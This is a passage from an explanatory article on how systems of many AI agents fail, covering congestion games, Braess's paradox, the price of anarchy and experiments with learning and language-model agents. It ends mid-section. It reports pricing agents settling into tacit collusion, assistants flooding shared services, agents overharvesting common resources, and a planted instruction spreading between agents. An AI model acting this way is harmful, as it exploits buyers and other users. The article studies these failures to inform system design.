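# How systems of many AI agents fail through congestion, cascades and tacit collusion

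## Failures that no single agent can prevent

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, and it can fail even when every agent in it works as intended. An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may be a language model with access to tools, a learning algorithm that sets prices, or software that follows fixed rules. Economists and engineers studied such failures among drivers, fishing fleets and traders long before language models existed. The subject has gained new interest now that companies sell assistants that book, buy and search for their customers.

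Suppose that ten people each have an assistant, and that all ten assistants need an answer from the same online service. The service is rate-limited: it answers one request every four seconds. It takes the waiting requests in random order and cannot recognise duplicates. If each assistant sends one request, a user waits 22 seconds on average. An assistant that sends three copies has three chances of an early place, and while the other nine send one each, its user waits only 13 seconds. The same reasoning holds for all ten, however. When each sends three copies, the service works through thirty requests to answer ten questions, and every user waits 31 seconds. An assistant that then went back to a single request on its own would leave its user waiting 58 seconds. (The average wait is 4(N + 1)/(n + 1) seconds, where N is the number of requests in the queue and n the number from one's own assistant.)

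*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern with a budget in place of a queue. An organisation gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits for an outside service. No agent has a reason to save credits, so together they exhaust the pool well before it renews. Every task then stalls, including those of agents that used few credits.

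### The basic terms

A table can show the whole problem for two assistants, A and B. Each cell gives the two users' average wait, so lower numbers are better.

| | B sends one request | B sends three copies |
|---|---|---|
| A sends one request | A: 6 s, B: 6 s | A: 10 s, B: 5 s |
| A sends three copies | A: 5 s, B: 10 s | A: 7 s, B: 7 s |

From the top left cell, if A switches to three copies, its own user gains one second and B's user loses four. Those four seconds are an externality, which is a harm or benefit that a choice brings to others rather than to the chooser.

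A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this table is the bottom right cell, where either assistant would lengthen its user's wait from 7 to 10 seconds by cutting back to one request. The social optimum is the set of choices with the lowest total cost, or the highest total benefit, for everyone counted. Here it is the top left cell, where the waits total 12 seconds, compared with 14 at the equilibrium. If only one assistant cuts back, the total rises to 15, because its user waits three seconds longer and the other user only two seconds less. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma.

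A systemic failure is a collective harm that arises from how agents interact and that no agent can prevent by changing only its own conduct. The harm can be as small as a slow queue. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the word "systemic" more narrowly, for significant impairment of a system or a large part of it, or for possible serious damage to social values, assets or goods. Its standard example is a blackout.

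### A bad equilibrium and a private escape

The queue of thirty requests is a bad equilibrium because every user would be better off if all the assistants held back, but none gains if only their own assistant does. Many collective failures look like bad equilibria from outside but are not. Suppose one of the ten assistants finds a second provider that is equally fast and idle. Its user now waits 4 seconds instead of 31. Once that option existed, the crowded state was no longer an equilibrium, since an agent could gain by changing its choice alone. But the switch barely changes the collective result, because the other nine assistants still send three copies each and their users wait 28 seconds, when single requests would have cut the wait to 20.

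A single agent often cannot prevent the failures caused by errors in shared information. If ten purchasing agents rely on one faulty stock figure, an agent that checks a second source protects its own principal from a bad order, but the other nine still place orders based on the faulty figure.

One can tell the two situations apart by changing a single agent's choice, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether that agent's principal does better. In a bad equilibrium, each agent already makes its best available choice given what the others do. Better information or a cleverer agent therefore won't change the result, and only a change in the rules, the payoffs or the ability to make binding agreements will. Where an agent can avoid the harm by changing its own behavior, its principal has a reason to invest in making it more cautious. Some improvement will then happen without outside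 intervention, but only as much as is worthwhile for each principal.

### Why more faithful agents do not solve the problem

Much work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means making a system do what the people it serves want. In the table, an assistant perfectly faithful to its user sends three copies whatever the other assistant does, because that minimises its user's wait. Both users would wait less with cruder assistants that could not duplicate requests. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning agents with different people does not prevent conflict among the agents if those people's interests diverge. They give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. They expect failures among agents with identical goals to ease as AI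 systems improve, but warn that more capable agents may produce worse results where their goals conflict with the desired outcome.

If people care about others and their agents act on that, a moderate degree of concern can sustain restraint but is not enough to restore it once both agents have abandoned it. Using the numbers in the table, suppose A's user counts each second of waiting by B's user as w seconds of his own. If w is at least one quarter, restraint is his best choice as long as B also restrains, so the social optimum becomes an equilibrium. Once both assistants are sending three copies, though, being the first to go back would lengthen his wait by three seconds and shorten that of B's user by two, so he would do it only if w exceeded one and a half.

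Reid and colleagues doubt that such concern would affect how the agents behave at all. They argue that an agent may overlook the goal of conserving a resource unless its instructions state it, and that an organisation that does configure its agents for restraint will lose out to others that take more. They base the second point on reasoning about repeated competition, not on measurements. The first has some experimental support. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language-model agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the fifteen models tested kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old. Collapse in GovSim also hurts the agents that cause it, so the figure reflects poor planning as well as conflicting interests.

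A faithful agent will look for the idle provider or check the second source, which protects its own user but does nothing for the other nine users. If all ten assistants are equally diligent and find the idle provider at the same moment, the queue moves there.

### Three mechanisms

A congestion trap is a lasting state in which agents overuse a shared resource and no agent acting alone can relieve it. The name is descriptive, and the established term for the underlying effect is congestion externality. When overuse destroys the resource instead of slowing it, economists call it the tragedy of the commons. The ten assistants are in a congestion trap. Reid and colleagues also give physical examples, such as agents that trade energy or manage a grid and together overdraw a reservoir or overload a transmission line. The shared resource can also be the time of the people who read what agents send.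 Adding capacity does not always help, since under Braess's paradox a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

An interdependence cascade is a failure or reaction that spreads because agents rely on one another's outputs, services or prices. This too is a descriptive label. Engineers call the same thing cascading failure, and financial economists often call it contagion. Sometimes an error, an outage or a malicious instruction passes from agent to agent. In other cases every agent works correctly and only the reaction spreads. Reid and colleagues imagine a market for insurance or household energy with a few sellers and many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly and the agents all switch to it. The seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest seller, which then raises its price too. An agent that sat out a round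 would not stop the cycle. But an agent exposed to a spreading error can often protect itself, so many cascades are cases of private escape.

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors hold prices above the competitive level without having made an agreement. Each seller's agent repeatedly sees the others' prices and adjusts its own. If rivals match every cut, a cut wins few customers and lowers everyone's margin. If they also tend to follow a rise, a seller that raises its price loses few customers. Prices can then settle high without any message between the agents. The sellers profit at the buyers' expense, so the result falls short of a social optimum only if the buyers are counted. Tacit collusion does not fit neatly into the definition of a systemic failure, because a large enough seller could bring prices down by permanently undercutting its rivals, at the expense of its own profit. But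 it could not gain by doing so as long as its rivals respond in kind, and no buyer's agent can restore competition by itself.

### How published catalogues divide the field

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) predates the commercial use of language-model agents and draws its examples from poker, finance and simple pricing programs. Manheim defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. He lists five failure modes. In accidental steering, agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. The other three modes are hostile, with one agent exploiting another's faulty model of the world, feeding it false or filtered evidence, or tampering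 with the system it runs on.

Two of Manheim's models bear on shared resources. In one, each agent i raises a quantity x<sub>i</sub>. The result they share is a + Σx<sub>i</sub> as long as the sum stays at or below a threshold T, and a − Σx<sub>i</sub> once it passes T. Even if the agents are collaborating, none can see the others' quantities, so none knows when to stop. His example is overfishing across several regions. In the other model, agents bid for a fixed resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. If all of them double their bids, the shares stay the same and each agent has less money left to use its share. Manheim judges failure by harm to the failing agent, so he doesn't include profitable collusion among his failure modes and mentions it only in passing.

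Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. This includes both bad equilibria and many private escapes. Collusion is cooperation that should not happen. They also list seven risk factors that can contribute to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security.

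Miscoordination is largely separate from congestion, cascades and tacit collusion. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which call for pulling over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which in the experiment called for pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the untrained models. Both agents had the same aim, and neither gained from the blockage. Because the researchers deliberately gave the agents conflicting rules, the result shows that incompatible conventions can defeat a shared goal, but not how often they would.

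Darius and colleagues sort seventeen risks into seven categories. Some come from earlier studies and others from two imagined futures, an electricity grid and a welfare administration run largely by agents. They class tacit collusion and echo chambers as risks of coalition-building, and divide cascades between risks that appear when a system starts up and risks that develop as it settles. The entry closest to the definition of a systemic failure given above is "Lack of System-Level Safety", which covers unsafe behaviour in a system made of individually safe agents. Because the method is exploratory, the taxonomy lists risks that are conceivable, some of which experiments have produced, but does not estimate how often they occur.

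In the Gradient Institute's report for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues classify systems by who can act: those that one organisation governs, those in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. Shared resources and collusion first appear at the middle level, where principals' interests diverge, although the credit pool example involves only one organisation. Cascades appear at more than one level.

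| Catalogue | Congestion trap | Interdependence cascade | Tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim | Accidental steering (overfishing); coordination failure (resource contention) | Accidental steering (two pricing programs that drove a biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars) | Passing remark |
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict, under social dilemmas | Risk factors only: network effects, destabilising dynamics, multi-agent security | Collusion, under markets |
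| Darius and colleagues | Mismanagement of shared resources | Strong coupling; herding; initial signal propagation | Tacit collusion |
| Reid and colleagues | Shared resource management failure | Propagation and contagion; destabilising dynamics | Algorithmic collusion |

None of the four catalogues has a single heading for cascades. They list a planted instruction that copies itself from agent to agent separately from a wave of selling, because the two have different causes and call for different engineering. Both involve one agent depending on another, which no test of an agent in isolation will reveal. Reid and colleagues make the general point that "failures do not decompose across individual agents", and so governance has to address the system as a whole.

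Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms for their report, a sample they call a snapshot. They found that organisations had many language-model agents by mid-2026 but rarely connected them on purpose, apart from coding tools that start helper agents to work on parts of a task. Agents more often interacted by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code. Much of the evidence on these mechanisms therefore comes from simulations and from older automation such as trading and pricing software.

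## How self-interested choices congest a shared resource

When an assistant can choose between two providers, its user's wait depends on how many other assistants choose the same one. Game theorists model such choices as congestion games, which the economist Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973. In a congestion game, each agent picks one or more resources from a set, such as a server or the stretches of road that make up a route. Using a resource carries a penalty, such as a delay, that depends only on how many agents use it. An agent's total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the resources it picks.

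### Why agents settle into a stable pattern

Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which each agent makes a definite choice instead of randomising. The proof uses a single number called the potential. Let c<sub>r</sub>(k) be the cost to each user of resource r when k agents use it, and let n<sub>r</sub> be the number of agents now using it. The potential is c<sub>r</sub>(1) + c<sub>r</sub>(2) + … + c<sub>r</sub>(n<sub>r</sub>), summed over all resources.

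An agent that leaves a resource removes the last term of that resource's sum, which equals the agent's cost there. An agent that joins a resource adds a new last term, which equals its new cost. So when one agent switches, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's cost. If agents switch one at a time, and only when it lowers their cost, every switch lowers the potential. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the switching must stop, and it stops where no agent can lower its cost by switching.

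Suppose each of the ten assistants from the earlier example sends one request, and a second, identical provider is available. The average wait at a provider with n requests is 2(n + 1) seconds. With all ten at the first provider, each user waits 22 seconds and the potential is 4 + 6 + … + 22 = 130. When one assistant moves to the second provider, its user's wait falls by 18 seconds, from 22 to 4, and the potential also falls by 18, to 112. The assistants stop moving once there are five at each provider, where every user waits 12 seconds and the potential is 80.

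The potential differs from the total delay, which is 120 seconds in that final arrangement. Each term in the potential is the delay an agent faces when it joins a resource, and it leaves out the externality, which is the delay the agent adds for those already there. Self-interested moves lower the potential without accounting for the externality, so they may end far from the social optimum, although with two identical providers they happen to reach it.

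### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network in which adding a road can make every driver's trip longer. Before the road is added, drivers travel from O to D through one of two midpoints, L or R. The narrow links O–L and R–D each have a travel time of x, the share of all drivers who use that link. The wide links L–D and O–R each have a travel time of 1, however many drivers use them. When half the drivers take the upper route O–L–D and half take the lower route O–R–D, every driver's travel time is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This split is both the equilibrium and the social optimum.

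Now the city builds a link from L to R that takes no time to cross. This opens a new route, O–L–R–D, that uses both narrow links and neither of the wide ones. The first driver to try it has a travel time of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so others follow. Once everyone takes this route, both narrow links carry all the traffic and each driver's travel time is 1 + 1 = 2. A driver who returns to the upper route still spends 1 on the narrow link O–L and 1 on the wide link, so switching back saves no time. The new link has raised everyone's travel time by a third.

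The harm grows as more drivers cross. Let u, d and c be the shares of drivers on the upper, lower and crossing routes. The upper route takes 1 + u + c, and the crossing route takes (u + c) + (d + c) = 1 + c, because the three shares add up to 1. Crossing is therefore faster than the upper route by u, and faster than the lower route by d, whatever the other drivers do. If the drivers who do not cross split evenly, the average travel time is 1.5 + c²/2. When a tenth of the drivers cross, the average is only 1.505, because the delay that the first crossers cause roughly equals the time they save. When half of them cross, the average is 1.625. Crossers then take 1.5, as they did before the link opened, while drivers on the old routes take 1.75. If more than half cross, the crossers are also worse off than they would be without the link, but each would lose time by going back alone.

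Closing the link restores the cost of 1.5, and a suitable toll on it would do the same. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) cites reports of the paradox from New York, Boston and Seoul. In the paper's model of the Amsterdam metro, however, added capacity helps. The total cost at equilibrium for 200 commuters falls from 9,700 to 7,349 with the North–South line, and to 6,648 with a further, hypothetical line. In all three versions, the equilibrium is also the social optimum.

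### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much self-interested choices can worsen a system's outcome. It is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total cost at the social optimum. It equals 1 in the metro model and 2/1.5 = 4/3 in Braess's network.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) shows that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in a network of any size with linear delays. Braess's network reaches this bound, so no such network does worse. The result assumes that the delay on each link is ax + b, where x is the traffic on the link and a and b are not negative, and that each user is too small to affect the traffic alone.

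A short, more recent proof gives the same bound. Let f<sub>e</sub> be the traffic on link e at equilibrium, g<sub>e</sub> the traffic on it at the optimum, a<sub>e</sub> the rate at which its delay rises with traffic, and C(f) and C(g) the total delays at equilibrium and at the optimum. At equilibrium every user is already on a fastest route, so if link delays stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, rerouting everyone to the optimal pattern could not lower the total. C(f) is therefore at most the total delay of the optimal pattern at those fixed values, which equals C(g) plus the sum of a<sub>e</sub>g<sub>e</sub>(f<sub>e</sub> − g<sub>e</sub>) over all links. Since g<sub>e</sub>(f<sub>e</sub> − g<sub>e</sub>) is never larger than f<sub>e</sub>²/4, this sum is at most C(f)/4. Hence C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, which rearranges to C(f) ≤ (4/3)C(g).

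The worst case can be higher when the bound's assumptions don't hold. For linear costs, it rises to 5/2 when there are finitely many users and each has a noticeable effect. Steeper costs matter more for computer services, because waiting times grow sharply as a server nears capacity. If each link behaves like a queue with random arrivals, the total traffic is R and the smallest link has capacity u > R, the worst-case ratio is (1 + √(u/(u − R)))/2. This is about 1.2 when R is 50% of u, 2.1 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%. Overuse by agents therefore wastes little when a service is lightly loaded, but can multiply everyone's wait when it is near capacity.

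### Agents that learn their routes

The price of anarchy describes agents that have reached an equilibrium. Software agents that learn from experience may never reach one, which can leave them better off in Braess's network.

Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 Q-learning agents on the network for 100,000 rounds and repeated each setting 40 times. Each agent kept an estimate Q of the result of each route, based only on its own travel times. After taking a route and getting the result r, it updated that route's estimate to Q + α(r − Q). The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher rate gives the latest trip more weight relative to earlier ones. In 99% of rounds, each agent took the route with the best estimate, and in the rest it took a random one.

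The agents' average cost dropped suddenly towards 1.5, crept back up towards the equilibrium cost of 2, and dropped again. Carissimo and colleagues attribute this cycle to outdated estimates, because an agent updates its estimate for a route only when it takes that route. Averaged over time, learned coordination kept the cost below equilibrium, although no agent aimed at it or sent a message. The cost was lowest at learning rates of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

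The gain disappeared in a variant where agents also updated their estimates for the routes they had not taken, as fast as for their own route. The cycles stopped and costs rose back to the equilibrium level. Yet any single agent does better by using this information. Designers face a similar conflict between individual and collective interest when they choose a learning rate. If everyone else's agent learns at a rate of 0.6, a designer does best with a rate of about 0.01, because slow averaging filters out the noise that fast learners create. If all the others learn slowly, a fast learner does best. No shared rate is an equilibrium among the designers, including the rate that serves everyone best.

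Carissimo and colleagues conclude that independent designers would end up with a mixture of rates and little or no improvement on the equilibrium cost. Their experiments support the prediction of mixed rates more directly than the prediction about cost. They tested a single deviating agent against populations with uniform rates, and against some with varied rates, but did not report the cost in a mixture that was itself an equilibrium. A single operator that controlled every agent, such as a traffic authority, could set the favourable rate for all of them.

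Differences in learning speed also affect how delays are divided among agents. Michailidis and colleagues ran 200 Q-learners on a version of Braess's network with two starting points and 100 agents at each. The agents explored gradually less over 10,000 rounds. When both groups learned at the same rate, total travel time settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, its travel times stayed shorter, while the overall inefficiency was about the same. An operator who monitored only the average would miss that fast learners were gaining at the expense of slow ones.

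### Language-model agents on the same network

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so past rounds can affect its choices only if the program that runs it describes them in the prompt. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, tested how much that description affects agents' behavior. They repeated a 2009 laboratory experiment, replacing its 18 human participants with 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In each of 40 rounds, every agent chose a route and received 400 points minus its travel cost.

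In this version, each agent on a narrow link loses 10 points for every agent using it, and each agent on a wide link loses 210. Without the connecting link, nine of the 18 agents take each route, and everyone loses 90 + 210 = 300. With it, an agent loses at most 180 on a narrow link, even when all 18 use it, so each agent always loses the fewest points by taking the crossing route. When all of them cross, everyone loses 180 + 180 = 360.

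The experimenters varied three features of the prompt. Each prompt contained either the full transcript of earlier rounds or a short summary. It reported either the points an agent had earned or its regret, the number of points it lost by not taking the best route in that round. It also listed either everyone's route choices or only the agent's own. The table gives the average number of agents, out of 18, on the crossing route.

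| Information about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned, everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Points earned, own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The human players averaged 14.8. On the same network with the same costs, the same model averaged well below that or above it, depending on how the program described the past.

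Goodyear and colleagues judge how well agents play by how close they come to equilibrium. That is a fair measure for a single agent, which always does better by crossing, but on this network equilibrium is bad for the group. Summaries brought the agents closer to equilibrium and generally reduced the points they earned. On the network without the connecting link, where equilibrium is good for everyone, summaries raised the points earned. Agents that received full transcripts there tended to crowd onto the same route. On average, only about 15% of them took the emptier route, compared with about 40% of agents that received summaries and 50% at equilibrium.

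The agents that stayed off the crossing route probably did so out of confusion rather than for the common good. The agents' reasoning shows that those with full transcripts often reacted only to the previous round, and that those that saw everyone's choices sometimes followed the crowd by mistake. If confusion kept congestion low, the effect is unlikely to last as models improve. The study tested only one model, so how newer reasoning models would play under each kind of prompt is an open question.

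### Resources that can run out

A road recovers as soon as the traffic leaves it, but a fishery or a forest may not. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, include such a resource among their test games. In their common-pool game, n agents share a stock S<sub>t</sub> that can grow to at most k. In each round an agent takes either a restrained share, S<sub>t</sub>/2n, or a heavy one of twice that size, S<sub>t</sub>/n. If n<sub>c</sub> agents restrain themselves, the stock left after the harvest is

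S′<sub>t</sub> = S<sub>t</sub>n<sub>c</sub>/2n,

and it then regrows to

S<sub>t+1</sub> = min(S′<sub>t</sub> + 2S′<sub>t</sub>(1 − S′<sub>t</sub>/k), k).

If the stock starts full (S<sub>1</sub> = k) and every agent restrains itself, half the stock remains. The growth term is then 2 × (k/2) × (1/2) = k/2, which refills the stock completely, so the agents can repeat this forever. If every agent takes the heavy share in a single round, n<sub>c</sub> is zero, so nothing remains. Growth is proportional to what remains, so the stock is zero in every later round, whatever the agents do.

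The equation also shows that if the same fraction q of agents takes the heavy share every round, the stock settles above zero only when q is less than one third. When q is larger, the stock shrinks by some proportion each round until almost nothing is left.

Individual agents still have a reason to take more. If one restrained share of the full stock counts as one unit, an agent in a group that always restrains earns 20 units over the game's 20 rounds. In a group of four, an agent that always takes the heavy share while the other three restrain earns about 23 units, and each of the others earns less than 12. In a group of 64, doing the same nearly doubles the agent's earnings and hardly lowers the stock, because the damage is spread over many more agents. If every agent takes the heavy share, each earns 2 units in the first round and nothing afterwards.

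One agent also cannot save the stock alone. If the other three agents in a group of four always take the heavy share, an agent that starts with restraint earns at most about 1.7 units over the whole game, compared with 2 if it takes the heavy share too. Everyone taking the heavy share is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the game can end in a tragedy of the commons.

### Groups of up to 256 language-model agents

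Willis and colleagues developed their tests with an example similar to the queue of assistants in mind. They used two games besides the common pool. In the public goods game, each agent either keeps or contributes one unit, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all agents. In the collective risk game, every agent receives two units if at least half of them give up one unit each, so contributions beyond half are wasted.

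Because asking a model for every decision of hundreds of agents would have been expensive, the researchers had each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program. The program chooses an action in each round from the game so far, including how many agents cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one. Each model produced 512 strategies per attitude for each game, which made 9,216 across all models, attitudes and games.

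The first test mixed one model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Welfare is the total reward on a scale from 0% for the worst result possible in the game to 100% for the best. It fell in all three games when selfish strategies came to dominate a group, but the models differed widely in how soon and how far:

- In the public goods game, Gemini's strategies kept welfare fairly high even in wholly selfish groups. Welfare for Claude and GPT collapsed once the collective share dropped to around 40%, and GPT's selfish majorities came close to the worst possible result.
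- In the collective risk game, all three did best with about equal numbers of the two attitudes, because groups with many more collective strategies contributed more than the threshold required. Selfish majorities did worse as groups grew.
- In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in every mixture in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 even wholly collective groups reached only 50% of the possible welfare. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies kept welfare high at every group size when no selfish ones were present.

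A developer who tested Gemini's common-pool strategies only in groups of four would have found them the most robust of the three and missed their failure in groups of 64. A collective instruction did not guarantee a sustainable harvest, either.

The second test asked which strategies would spread if users copied one another. The researchers simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Every user's agent played several games in groups of either 4 or 64. The user then compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude the larger the other's advantage. The probability of copying ranged from about 27% for the least successful peer possible to about 73% for the most successful. Rare random changes kept every option available. The table shows the makeup of the population after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 runs.

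| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in every game and welfare collapsed. Small groups did better, and in two of the games they kept many collective users. Willis and colleagues attribute this to chance differences between groups. Some groups of four contain only collective agents, and these do so well that other users copy them. In a group of 64 this almost never happens, and a selfish agent nearly always has some cooperators to exploit.

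These figures depend on how strongly success attracts imitators, although larger groups carried the greater risk across the settings the researchers tried. The model leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs, either of which would slow the drift. The researchers also used small, inexpensive models with little time to reason, and instructed them to be selfish. The study doesn't establish how many real users would give such an instruction or how larger models would interpret it. The paper presents its results as signs of risk, not as predictions.

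None of these routing and resource experiments allowed the agents to communicate or negotiate. The Q-learners received travel times, the GPT-4o agents received route choices and points, and the strategy programs received a count of cooperators. These conditions match the case Willis and colleagues set out to study, in which assistants belong to strangers and interact only through a crowded service. They match less well where agents can recognise one another, promise restraint or penalise broken promises. Willis and colleagues suggest communication channels, reputation and limits on what agents may do as possible remedies but did not test them.

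## How agents that reason alike crowd the same resource

The proof that switching agents settle into an equilibrium assumes that they switch one at a time, but agents that see the same information and reason alike tend to switch together. If the ten assistants all move to the idle second provider at once, the queue forms there instead. If they then respond to the new queue as they did to the old one, they all move back. Assistants in identical positions have to make different choices to reach the even split of five at each provider.

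### The El Farol problem

*Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) illustrates this difficulty with a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks.

A forecast that everyone shares turns out wrong because everyone acts on it. If all 100 people expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Any fixed rule for deciding from past attendance whether to go has the same flaw, because attendance is either 0 or 100 when everyone follows it. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, a commentary on Arthur's paper, Kets concludes that a stable pattern can emerge only if people continue to differ from one another.

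Arthur simulated such differences by writing several dozen forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and giving each of 100 simulated people a random handful. Each person acted on whichever of their own rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always converged to 60. The particular rules in use kept changing, but on average about 40% of them predicted more than 60 visitors and 60% predicted fewer. If 70% of the rules predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people came, and rules that had predicted about 30 gained credibility, which restored the balance. Attendance still fluctuated around 60, so the bar was too crowded on some nights. Zambrano (2004) later analysed the problem as a game and showed why attendance in the simulation comes to resemble an equilibrium in which people randomise.

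If everyone in Arthur's model had the same set of rules, they would all find the same rule most accurate, and all 100 people would go to the bar or stay at home together. Copies of one language model are closer to this case than people are, although their answers vary somewhat at random and their prompts may differ.

### The random benchmark

Agents can avoid all acting the same way if each decides at random, independently of the others. Suppose N agents share a resource that can serve C requests per round, and each agent makes a request with probability p. Expected demand is Np, which equals capacity when p = C/N. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses this rule as a benchmark for language-model agents.

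Agents that follow this rule still sometimes overload the resource. With three agents and a capacity of one, each agent makes a request with probability 1/3. The chance that none does is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. In the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9%, two or three agents make requests and overload the resource. With four agents and a capacity of two, each makes a request with probability 1/2, and the overload rate is 5/16, or 31.25%. Agents that made requests less often would cause fewer overloads but leave more capacity unused.

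These rates hold only if the agents choose independently. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always match. Each agent's choice has a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents adds a covariance of ρp(1 − p). The variance of total demand is therefore

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 100 agents each send a request with probability p = 0.5 and choose independently, total demand has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. A correlation of 0.1 between their choices multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the standard deviation to about 16.5, while average demand stays at 50. If demand follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a service that can handle 60 requests is overloaded in about 2% of rounds when the agents choose independently, and in about a quarter of rounds when the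 correlation is 0.1. Among four agents, the same correlation multiplies the variance by only 1.3, so a test on a small group could easily miss the effect.

### Small groups of language models

Mori and Johnson ran 43 games, each with three or four language-model agents, a capacity of one or two requests, and 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent was told the number of agents and the capacity, and was shown total demand in recent rounds, typically the last five to ten. An agent gained a point if it made a request and demand stayed within capacity, or if it made no request and demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

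With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8%, and both figures are well above the benchmark of 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents found the same spurious patterns in a short history and acted on them together, and that more capable models may do this more.

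The paper also warns that the comparison between larger and smaller models is not fully controlled, because the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. Personality had a large effect. When three agents running on larger models shared a resource with a capacity of one, they overloaded it in 25% of rounds when cautious, 70% when contrarian, 81% when told that patterns repeat, and 89% when optimistic. A different mix of personalities could therefore account for the whole gap between larger and smaller models.

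Agents that reason alike can also crowd a resource because they share a bias towards using it, even if their choices are uncorrelated from round to round. With a capacity of two, an overload takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the agents made at least 2.2 requests per round on average. The larger models therefore made requests too often, whether or not they tended to make them at the same time. The optimistic groups also had this problem. Their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round, but three agents that independently make requests in 80% of rounds will overload a capacity of one in about 90% of them.

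The scoring rule encourages frequent requests. Suppose that three of the four agents follow the benchmark and request half the time. The fourth then wins a point in half of all rounds if it always requests, but in only an eighth if it never does. In the equilibrium where all four request with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is no higher than that, so independent agents pursuing their own scores could have produced it.

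After the games, Mori and Johnson used a clustering program to sort the 154 agents from all the games into three types, which they call tribes. The name is misleading, because the agents did not communicate or form groups. Nearly half the agents made requests in about 85% of rounds and rarely succeeded. Another quarter made requests in only about 20% of rounds, and their longest run without obtaining the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. The rest made requests at a moderate rate and succeeded most often. None of the three types resembled the random benchmark.

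The clustering is also hard to reconcile with the headline result, if both describe the same games. It places 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent games with larger models in the moderate type, whose members made requests during overloads in only 21% of rounds on average. If four agents overload a capacity of two in 72.5% of rounds, that average must be at least 54%, because each overload requires requests from at least three agents.

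### Diversity and scarcity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether a mixture of models is safer than identical ones depends on the ratio of capacity to population, C/N. He simulated seven devices that shared a resource with a capacity of one to six. The devices ran six very small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with one model used twice.

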